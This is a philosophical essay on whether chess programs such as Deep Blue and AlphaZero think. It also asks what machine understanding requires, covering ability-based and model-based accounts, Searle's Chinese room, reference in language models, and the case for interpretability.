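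IBM largely sided with the sceptics. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997), a mailing-list post from the time of the 1997 match, reproduces a list of questions and answers in which the company wrote that Deep Blue "doesn't think, it reacts", and that it was less intelligent than the stupidest person. IBM may have had a commercial motive for saying this, since it would not have wanted the public to think it had built a rival to humans.

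If Searle's argument works, it works equally well against a program that looks at three positions and one that looks at three billion. He later wrote, in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, that even billions of symbol manipulations do not amount to meaning. So Searle may be right that Deep Blue understood nothing, but fast search would not be the reason. Other critics objected to the search itself, saying that running blindly through millions of lines isn't thinking, whatever the symbols mean.

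### Intelligence from steps that have none

The AI researcher Drew McDermott accepted the critics' conclusion but not their reasoning. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that they were asking for something no explanation of intelligence could provide. If one part of an explanation of intelligence were itself intelligent, that part would still need explaining. A complete explanation therefore has to end in steps that are not intelligent, and anyone who watched those steps one at a time would call them blind. The same is true of the brain, where each neuron carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, none of them intelligent, so if blind steps ruled out intelligence, people would not be intelligent either.

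Critics also said that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. McDermott asked how they knew. Their usual reason was that grandmasters aren't aware of doing it, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. He didn't believe that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does. He suggested that much of their skill might come from comparing the position on the board with some 10,000 positions they have studied. The player experiences this as insight because the right comparison just occurs to her. A computer doing the same would display all 10,000 comparisons, and spectators would call it laborious.

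This is a good reply to the charge of blindness, but only to that charge. Block's lookup machine also consists entirely of unintelligent steps and is unintelligent as a whole, so what matters is how the steps combine. McDermott observed that chess masters could follow a log of Deep Blue's calculations perfectly well. He thought this was why IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, since it would have been like letting him bug a rival's strategy meeting. A log from the lookup machine would show only which stored conversation it had picked.

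McDermott also wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, had used the same comparison a year earlier to draw the opposite conclusion. He said he used to believe chess required thought and now realised it didn't, because a player can bypass deep thinking just as a plane can fly without flapping. Hofstadter compares playing good chess to flying and thinking to flapping, while McDermott compares thinking to flying. The comparison can't settle which of them is right, because each assumes his answer when he chooses what flying stands for.

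### How grandmasters choose

Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review (2007), arguing that, as far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain is a search engine like Deep Blue, one that runs many processes in parallel and has excellent ways of avoiding unpromising lines. He allowed that the two search trees must have had very different shapes, because Kasparov could recognise and ignore huge regions that Deep Blue had to go through one position at a time. But he rejected as simply false many commentators' claim that the two methods were entirely different. He thought that saying Kasparov used "insight" explains nothing, because it means only that Kasparov doesn't know how his good moves come to him. Since nobody else knows either, Dennett concluded that there was no evidence yet that the methods were so different.

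That last step goes too far, because we can have good evidence that two processes differ without fully knowing how either works. In *Daniel Dennett exceeds his competence*, the pseudonymous blogger nnyhav pointed to chess problems in which the solver has to find a forced mate. Computers start by trying all the possibilities, which people do only as a last resort. If someone adds an irrelevant pawn, a person sees that nothing important has changed, while the program starts its whole analysis again.

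Experiments provide better evidence. In the early 1970s William Chase and Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random. Masters therefore recognise familiar groups of pieces, rather than just having better memories, and a familiar group can bring a good move to mind before any search begins. This fits McDermott's guess about stored positions quite well.

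The experiment doesn't rule out a vast unconscious search as well, and the brain might have the capacity for one. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would allow five million operations for each of 200 million positions. Grandmasters' mistakes are stronger evidence about whether such a search takes place. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a mate in one against the program Deep Fritz. To be sure of seeing it, he needed to check every reply to each of his possible moves, roughly 1,225 sequences in a typical position. Dennett could answer that Kramnik's brain had pruned the fatal line, but a search that prunes so severely at the second turn has very little in common with one that covers billions of positions.

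Estimates of how many positions chess players consciously look at are low. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision. So McDermott was right that introspection can't show how grandmasters choose. Dennett was right that Kasparov and Deep Blue both searched and pruned, though the critics were also right that they did so very differently. That difference doesn't show that only one of them was thinking, unless thinking has to be done in the human way.

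### How much the speed explained

*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) gives two explanations for Deep Blue's win in the 1997 match. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credited "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata looked at what had changed since Deep Blue's 1996 defeat and mostly credited its chess knowledge.

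They started from the fact that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed. After pruning, Deep Blue had on average four or five live options at each turn. With *b* live options, a search that goes *d* turns deep examines about *bᵈ* positions. A machine that becomes *k* times as fast can therefore look further ahead, in the same time, by

$$\Delta d=\frac{\log k}{\log b}\ \text{turns}.$$

For *k* = 2, this gives 0.5 turns of extra depth when *b* is 4 and 0.43 when *b* is 5. That seems too little to explain the qualitative change that Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched all noticed, especially in the machine's ability to play differently in different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata attributed the change to the library of openings, better scoring of the positions at the end of each line and, above all, the recognition of patterns. For example, Deep Blue could value a bishop more highly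 with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

The calculation is sound, but it explains only one year's improvement, not how the machine became so strong. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, traces the project back to 1985 and describes the extraordinary lengths its builders went to for speed from the start. Their early machine, Chiptest, examined up to 50,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was 4,000 times as fast, which by the same formula adds five or six turns of depth. Searle mentions press reports that Deep Blue routinely looked twelve turns ahead, so roughly half its depth came from a dozen years of faster hardware. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, treats speed as secondary but still important.

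In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), the philosopher Tim van Gelder concluded that Deep Blue thought about its moves and had a significant measure of intelligence in one formal domain, chess, but none in any other. He based this conclusion on the program's chess knowledge. He argued that no machine can try every possible sequence of moves, so a program needs rules of thumb, drawn from long experience of the game, to know what to ignore. One such rule, for finding checkmates, is to look first at moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. Deep Blue contained a great many of these rules, some developed with a grandmaster's help. Van Gelder rejected both the alarmist view that it was the first of an army of superhuman minds and the deflationary view that it was an overgrown cash register.

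Van Gelder, like Simon, treats the ability to ignore bad lines as a sign of intelligence, and overlooks how many lines a program can ignore without any chess knowledge. Alpha–beta pruning, which only compares numbers, can cut the usual 35 legal moves to the equivalent of about √35, or 5.9, if the program always looks at the best moves first. That is close to Simon and Munakata's four or five. To put the best moves first, the program does need some knowledge of which moves are good. But ignoring most of the possibilities is weaker evidence of thought than Simon and van Gelder took it to be.

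### A program that searched less

Simon and Munakata expected knowledge to gradually replace brute force as the main source of a program's strength, and they urged researchers to build systems that learn for themselves. Twenty years later DeepMind built such a system, AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no handwritten scoring (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end.

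To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game. In each one, it picks moves that its neural network rates highly, that have turned out well in earlier simulations, and that it has not yet tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and AlphaZero averages that estimate into the values of the moves that led there. In the real game, it favours the moves it tried most often in the simulations.

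During training AlphaZero played against itself, beginning with random moves. After each game the program adjusted the network to reduce an error whose two main parts are

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}.$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result the network predicted. The second part is smallest when the network's move probabilities **p** match the probabilities **π** from the search. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took time to find, and better predictions make the next search more selective. This is roughly how a player who has worked through many positions comes to see the right move at a glance, though no one has shown that the brain learns this way.

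AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute a move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined far fewer positions than its opponent.

| Player | Positions a second | Positions in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, by Schaeffer's estimate | 2 | 120 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 | 4.8 million |
| Stockfish, 2017 | 70 million | 4.2 billion |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 12 billion |

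Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero examined 40,000 times as many as Kasparov, so in this respect it was much closer to Stockfish than to a person. Counting positions also leaves out much of the brute force, which had moved from the search into the evaluation and training. AlphaZero's large network needed far more arithmetic to judge a position than Stockfish's handwritten formula did, and before the match AlphaZero had used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games.

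Search still mattered. DeepMind (2018) reports that the version of AlphaZero it published that year examined 60,000 positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish. According to chess24, this version won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match. It still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about 10,000 times fewer positions per move, but it lost with a thirtieth of the time. Today's Stockfish combines a learned evaluation with a very fast search, so the two have turned out to work well together.

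### The same moves, a million times slower

Counting the positions a player examines seems to be a poor way to measure thinking. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once measured it this way, in a passage Searle quoted against him. Kurzweil wrote that one could say Deep Blue was thinking through every move and countermove, while Kasparov didn't have time to think very much. Taken literally, this means that the world champion did very little thinking during the hardest match of his life.

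In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett asked whether speed matters in itself. He imagined two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. In one sense they can do the same things, because they compute the same function. But only the fast one can steer a body through the real world, where a creature must work out what is happening in time to survive. Dennett therefore called speed "of the essence" for intelligence, and thought we might reasonably call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one. He meant speed relative to the surroundings. If everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could also run a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing.

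Chess is a good place to test whether speed matters, because the board doesn't change while a player thinks. If Deep Blue ran a million times slower, with no chess clock, a move that took three minutes would take nearly six years, but the same calculation would produce the same move. So the calculation's speed can't determine whether it counts as thinking.

Now suppose the clock stays on. The slowed machine has only three minutes and examines 200 positions a second. By the formula above, it loses between eight and a half and ten turns of depth, which leaves two or three of the original twelve. It would choose different moves, most of them worse. Speed matters here because a faster machine completes more of the calculation before it has to act.

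Dennett's point has force for anything that has to act in a changing world, such as a driver who must notice a pedestrian in time to stop. But it concerns whether a system can use its intelligence in time. It supports neither the claim that examining 200 million positions a second rules out thought nor the claim that it must amount to thought.

### Narrowness, borrowed knowledge and transfer

Deep Blue worked out what would follow from a move before making it, which is a large part of what people mean by thinking about a move. The better objections to saying that Deep Blue thought concern things other than the search itself.

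McDermott's own objection was that Deep Blue was too narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought breadth was essential to intelligence, so he credited Deep Blue with only "a little bit" of it. Van Gelder traced the same worry back to Descartes, who proposed to identify an automaton by conversing with it and testing it on a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue fails both tests, but van Gelder thought this showed only that there are several kinds of intelligence, and that common sense is a different kind from skill at formal games. He and McDermott disagree mainly about what counts as intelligence, rather than about what Deep Blue could do. Van Gelder also guessed that computers might take centuries to acquire common sense, and that nobody could build a machine that conversed convincingly without first learning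 much more about what ordinary people know. Language models have since held convincing conversations without a theory of what ordinary people know.

One complaint is that Deep Blue borrowed its understanding of chess from other people. IBM's publicity described Kasparov as playing "the ghosts of grandmasters past", and Searle thought Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers. Dennett replied that Kasparov had also borrowed, from coaches, books and generations of earlier players. That is true, but Kasparov could study an old game and draw his own lessons from it, whereas Deep Blue's designers did most of that work for the machine. The complaint therefore has some force against Deep Blue but very little against AlphaZero, which learned from its own games and independently found the twelve most popular human openings.

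AlphaZero is more open to the objection that its skill does not transfer. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a general method can also be strong, since the same design mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so each copy was a specialist. A person who has learned chess can bring habits such as keeping her king safe to her first game of shogi, while the shogi copy started again from random moves.

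Search is the part of Deep Blue that transfers best to other games. Bobby Fischer proposed a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces before each game, which makes memorised openings almost useless. In his MIT Technology Review essay, Dennett leaves open whether this change would hurt people or computers more. Deep Blue would have lost the benefit of its opening library, but its search could have worked as before once the programmers had entered the new starting position. Minimax search works for any game in which two players take turns and can see everything, provided someone or something supplies the rules and a way to score positions. Deep Blue's programmers supplied both, but when GPT-6 Astra wrote a route-finder for an unfamiliar maze, it had to find out the rules for itself and decide that a search was worth running.

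## What does understanding require beyond right choices?

Someone can agree that Deep Blue thought about its moves and still doubt that it understood chess. Her reason will depend on what she thinks understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort out such disagreements without taking sides. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and says that the system should be specified as carefully as the target. The system could be a class of models, one trained model, a model with access to tools, or a model together with the person using it.

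Even after specifying the system and what it is supposed to understand, one still has to say what understanding consists in. Chen and colleagues sort the answers into two families. On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to perform well with it across a range of cases. On a model-based account, it means having inner representations or procedures that capture how the thing works. Supporters of either account can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

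### Two ways to predict a fall

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. One of them, LOOK-UP, has a finite list of observed falls and returns the matching entry. The other, EQUATION, calculates

$$d=\tfrac12\,g\,t^2,$$

where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so real objects fall a little less far than it predicts, while the observed distances already include the effect of the air. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

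Two imaginary scientists agree on all this but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because she thinks test performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks test performance is only indirect evidence of understanding. He picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which is at best implicit in LOOK-UP's list.

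Dr Benchmark's ranking depends on which times the examiner picks, even for someone who cares only about performance. Suppose LOOK-UP is right whenever the time is on its list and wrong whenever it isn't, while EQUATION answers 76% of questions correctly whichever times are used. LOOK-UP's score is then the share of questions that use listed times. It beats EQUATION if 83% of the times are on its list, loses if 50% are, and gets nothing right if all the times are new. So, as Chen and colleagues point out, an ability-based account that requires success in new cases ranks EQUATION first. The two accounts rank these programs differently only if the ability is as narrow as the original test.

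A more detailed table would be harder to detect. Suppose it listed the distance fallen in a vacuum for every tenth of a second, and the program drew a straight line between neighbouring entries. Its answers for the times in between would be off by at most about 1.2 centimetres. To detect the table, an examiner would have to ask about a much longer fall than any listed, or ask a different kind of question.

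### Understanding as ability

Ability-based accounts owe a lot to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, a person understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever goes on in her head. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, extends the idea to AI. He says that his watch, which reminds him to stand up every hour, doesn't understand, because it doesn't register that he is ill and should be left alone. He thinks that understanding belongs to a web of abilities that includes deliberating, deciding and caring, and that people judge it against a comparison class. A teenager who understands calculus well for a high-school student may understand it badly by the standards for an engineer. Stokhof therefore doesn't treat "Do AI systems understand?" as a yes-or-no question.

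The best argument for this account is that it fits how people judge each other. A teacher finds out whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems, including some of a kind the pupil hasn't seen. The account also lets us compare people and machines on more equal terms, because nobody has to find a humanlike mental state inside the machine. Stokhof warns that people and machines may still not be doing the same thing, since human abilities serve needs that come from having a human body.

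James Woodward, a philosopher of science, offers a more exact test. He grounds understanding in the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A physics student should be able to say that an object would fall four times as far in twice the time, that doubling its weight would make no difference in a vacuum, and that on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, it would fall about 3.2 metres in two seconds. EQUATION can answer only the question about time, because time is its only input. Its formula includes the strength of gravity, but the program has no way to vary it. By Woodward's test, EQUATION understands how distance depends on time and very little else about falling.

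The main difficulty for ability-based accounts is that an examiner sees only a sample of what a system can do. If EQUATION does well on tests with objects falling in a vacuum, she could credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Further tests can narrow the choice, but the ability she attributes will always cover cases she hasn't tested. The same score can also mean different things for different systems. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a language model that scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law student with that score probably has some experience of legal work and can apply their knowledge to new cases. The model has no such experience, and the exam may not show whether its knowledge generalises.

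Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but it may have done so partly by using shortcuts. The doctor wants to know how it did on patients similar to this one. But which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she is asking the model to identify. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about the process that produces the model's answers, because only something that persists from case to case can justify trusting its answer in a new case.

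This is a strong argument for looking inside the model, but it doesn't show that understanding consists in what the doctor would find there. A defender of the ability-based account can reply that the model's inner workings matter to her because they help her predict what it can do with this patient.

### Understanding as an inner model

The argument for a model-based account is clearest when two systems perform equally well. If an examiner asks only about listed times, and air resistance is negligible, LOOK-UP and EQUATION give the same answers. Dr Decode can still say how they differ, and that difference explains why EQUATION would also succeed with new times. Many researchers look for a "world model". Chen and colleagues, following the cognitive scientists Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, describe this as a representation that preserves the structure of something in the world and affects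 behaviour. A world model of an epidemic, for instance, would preserve who is near whom and who can infect whom.

Inner models also vary in depth. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, but someone who knows Newton's laws can derive Kepler's from them, so on one view a model that includes Newton's is deeper. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three levels for language models. At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, the model connects the different ways one thing can appear, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" lead to the same representation. At the middle level, understanding of the state of the world, it links such representations into facts and tracks changes. At the highest level, principled understanding, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them. A program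 that changed from LOOK-UP to EQUATION would have reached the highest level for this one small subject.

But it isn't obvious how accurate the inner model has to be. EQUATION's formula leaves out the air, so it is false of any object that falls through air. Some philosophers say that such idealisations provide understanding even though they are false. Others say that understanding has to be true, and that an idealisation helps only through the parts it gets right. Both sides can credit EQUATION with some understanding, because it gets the effect of gravity right.

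A more serious objection is that the right inner model might not affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that she understands the law. The natural fix is to require the representation to guide behaviour, as Yildirim and Paul's definition does, but that brings back part of the ability-based account.

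Queloz and Beckmann accept this mixture. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with each day's jurors reading and adding to the notes on a shared table. Some jurors are experts, others count how often a name comes up, and none of this shows in the verdict. A model's answer, they argue, also comes from many mechanisms that work in parallel and vary in quality, and the rest can override a good one. So for understanding, they require that a sound mechanism exists, that the model reliably uses it in the right cases, and that it controls the output. If they are right about how language models work, a model's failure to explain a solution doesn't show that it lacks understanding, because the mechanisms that solve a problem may have little to do with the ones that explain the solution. In people, these abilities usually go together, which is why we often take a person's failure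 to explain something as a sign that they don't understand it.

Whether a system understands can depend on which account of understanding is used. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a machine that succeeds on benchmarks but has no satisfactory world model. The machine understands on an ability-based account, but not on one that requires such a model.

### The right history, the right experience

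One proposed requirement for understanding is the right causal history. Suppose a network labels a photograph "class 949". We can learn from its inner activity which visual features it associates with that label, and from its performance which pictures it gives the label to. But to know that 949 means strawberries, we also have to know that the network learned the label from pictures of strawberries, and that the people who labelled those pictures meant strawberries by it.

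Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from their sessions. The program has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Intuitively, it understands only the Alex it has met. If so, the difference must come from the program's history, because its current state would be the same whichever Alex it had met.

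That seems right about whom the program's understanding is *of*. It is less convincing as a condition on having any understanding, because the program would be just as helpful to the other Alex from the moment she sat down. Chen and colleagues know of nobody who has developed history into a general account of understanding. It can also pull against ability. Training a model on text or images that another model generated sometimes improves its performance, although it weakens the connection to the real thing. (If developers repeat this for several generations, performance collapses as well.)

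The case for requiring conscious experience is strongest when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter "you don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she can use the word correctly. Understanding a grieving friend may also require some sense of what grief is like. Experience might even matter in astronomy, where someone can know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still feel that she understands this better after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

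The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding, since people can follow a proof happily and then fail to reproduce it. Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience in a machine, and experience doesn't help distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since presumably neither has any. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps people can build a good inner model of love only by having been in love, but the understanding consists of the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits language models with something close to "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not with the embodied, experiential kind that people have.

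### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding is that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program and however well it performs. Searle (1980) gave the original version in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, and the man playing chess from a rule book is a later variant. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI said that such a program literally understood the story.

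Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies the symbols purely by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes out answers. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, his answers in both languages look as good as a native speaker's. But he understands only the English ones.

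Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also argued more generally that a program works on symbols according to their form (syntax), and that no amount of syntax is enough to produce meaning (semantics).

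Chen and colleagues liken the man in the room to LOOK-UP, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on the man having a list. A man in another room could do EQUATION's work by hand. He gets a slip marked 2, squares the number, multiplies by 4.9 and hands back a slip marked 19.6, without knowing that the numbers have anything to do with falling. The argument therefore challenges model-based accounts as much as ability-based ones, since the man carries out a procedure that captures the dependence but understands nothing about it.

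The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". Since everything in the system would be in him, he concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

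That conclusion doesn't follow. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that a person's brain may solve equations to catch a cricket ball even if she can't solve them herself. David Cole, another philosopher, imagines the people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or express his beliefs. If any understanding produces them, it isn't his, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that there is none.

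None of this shows that there is any understanding in the room. Searle objected that the systems reply assumes what it is meant to prove, since its only grounds are the program and the good answers, and the dispute is about whether those are sufficient. He added that his stomach also has inputs, processing and outputs, so on the same grounds it too might understand. A supporter of a model-based account can reply that nothing in a stomach represents restaurants. Searle would answer that nothing in the room does either, except to the people who wrote the program and read its output.

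Other critics propose connecting the program to the world by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle noticed that this reply concedes part of his case, because it makes understanding depend on more than manipulating symbols. He also thought it failed, because the camera would just send more symbols into the room. The man would process them without knowing that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he passed out were moving the robot.

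Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended the idea that thinking is computation, answered that a man shuffling paper inside a robot's head provides the wrong kind of causal link to the world, but that another kind might be right. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but he would be using his human mind to do it, so we would learn little about the program.

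Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines. He allowed that beings made of other materials might think too, as long as their parts had the same causal powers as a brain, but he didn't say which powers those were. He argued that a simulation lacks them, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a computer simulates a clerk adding up a bill and gets the actual total. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the rainstorm example doesn't show which it is.

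Much of the disagreement is about whose point of view matters. Searle asks what he would be aware of in the room. That is the right question if understanding is partly a conscious experience. In 2010 he restated his conclusion as one about consciousness and the capacity of mental states to be about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support that shift. If understanding is instead an ability or a working inner model, what Searle would be aware of matters much less. The room then shows that good answers don't prove understanding, as Block's machine had also shown, but leaves open whether some programs understand.

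### Words and what they refer to

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower objection, which applies to models that learn only from text. They argued that meaning connects words to what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside language, and that a system that sees only the words cannot learn that connection. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

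The example's prediction about performance now looks wrong, because a language model trained on a lot of text about bears can give sensible advice about them. The claim about meaning could still be true, since the advice might come from people who knew what bears were and wrote it down.

Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to the man himself. Language models learn the name from texts that community wrote. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, among others, argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer. Critics answer that the model isn't a member of the community because it lacks either the bodily contact with the world or the intention to communicate that a speaker needs. Others, such as Jessica Pepp, dispute that reference requires such intentions.

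Even if the defenders are right about reference, that shows less about understanding than it may seem. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" still referred to elms. A word can refer to something because of how other people use it, so the speaker may understand almost nothing about that thing.

Stokhof goes further than Bender and Koller in one respect. He calls language models "models of language, not models of the world", and says that a model trained on randomly generated sentences would have the same structure and function as one trained on real texts. This is true of the training procedure but doubtful of the trained model. People write that dropped glasses break because dropped glasses do break. Random sentences would lack this regularity, so a network that learns to predict real text can pick up information about how the world works,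 even if it has never been shown a glass.

Many current systems don't rely on text alone. Some learn from images, and Chen and colleagues think that, on an account that includes history, a system with pictures of strawberries as well as words plausibly understands strawberries better than one with words alone. Others use tools that return results from the world. People can also connect a system to the world by labelling pictures or correcting its answers. If the system is meant to understand a virtual world, the contact it needs is with that world. GPT-6 Astra had first-hand contact with the ARC-AGI-3 games because it found out what the controls did by trying them. Searle could still say that all of this reaches the system as symbols. But signals from the eyes reach the brain as electrical pulses, and nobody thinks this prevents people from understanding what they see.

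### "This model understands chess"

Chess avoids some of these difficulties because a written move can be a real move. People have played by post for centuries, and in those games a card that reads "N–KB3" is itself the move. In 1948, long before Searle imagined his chess room, Turing wrote about a paper chess program whose human operator didn't need to know that the symbols were about chess. The systems reply concerns whether the operator, the instructions and the paper together understand the game, and the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

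The same question arises for the grandmaster-level chess system that Ruoss and colleagues built. It combines a network that scores moves with a simple program that picks the best one, and it uses Stockfish in overwhelmingly winning positions.

| What understanding takes | The network alone | The network and the move-picking program | With Stockfish as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good play | No, it scores moves but never chooses one | Yes, at grandmaster level, though it can fail to win won positions | Yes, and it also finishes off won games |
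| An inner model of the game | Unknown until someone looks inside | The rules for legal moves are explicit, the rest is unknown | Stockfish also works out replies explicitly |
| A history with chess | Yes, through moves that Stockfish had scored | The same | The same, and Stockfish adds its own history |
| Conscious experience | No evidence of any | No evidence of any | No evidence of any |

Woodward's questions give a more detailed result than the row for good play. The player can score an altered position, so it can answer what would change if White's pawn were one square further back. But it has no input for how knights move, just as EQUATION has none for the strength of gravity, so it can't answer what would change if knights moved like bishops. A good human player could at least begin to answer that. So even on an ability-based account with the most generous boundary, the player understands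 positions in chess better than it understands chess as one possible game among others.

How much that matters depends on what someone wants from the player. For someone who just wants strong moves, the first row of the table is enough. A grandmaster who hopes to learn new ideas from the network will care more about the inner model, because the network has to contain ideas she can learn. A child who wants a coach who knows how it feels to throw away a won game needs the coach to have experience, which adding Stockfish doesn't provide.

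## What happens inside systems that choose well?

A rating measures how well a chess network plays, but an examiner has to look inside the network to find out whether it contains a model of the game. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, makes the same case for intelligence in general. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers adapted psychological tests for the language model GPT-4 and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He argues that such tests work for children and crows because we already know a good deal about what goes on inside them. A child's brain closely resembles an adult's, so if adults pass a test by thinking, thinking is the best explanation of a child's success too. A language model has no brain and learned from a huge amount of internet text, so the same score needs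 a separate explanation.

Grzankowski illustrates what can go wrong with Clever Hans, a horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof but was responding to his handler's unintentional cues. He thinks language models may still show real sparks of intelligence, but that the evidence for this lies in their inner activity, not in their conversation. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, also wants researchers to stop aiming for high scores and uncover the mechanisms that produce them.

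### One answer, many mechanisms

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) states the problem more formally. For any output *o*, there is a set *M(o)* of mechanisms that could have produced it. For the right answer to a sum, the set includes working it out, remembering it from training, and reacting to the way the question is phrased. A test reveals the output but not which mechanism produced it. Konigsberg concludes that behavioural evidence alone cannot establish that a system reasons.

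A series of tests does better than this suggests. If a system gives the answers *o*₁ to *o*ₙ to *n* questions, its mechanism has to belong to every one of the corresponding sets:

$$M(o_1)\cap M(o_2)\cap\dots\cap M(o_n).$$

Asking more varied questions leaves fewer mechanisms that could explain a system's answers. One of Konigsberg's own examples narrows the possibilities using only questions and answers. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems, and in some conditions the models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points, as one would expect if the models matched each problem to similar ones from training. Konigsberg is still right that several mechanisms will always remain, and researchers can look inside a system to tell apart mechanisms that no question has yet separated.

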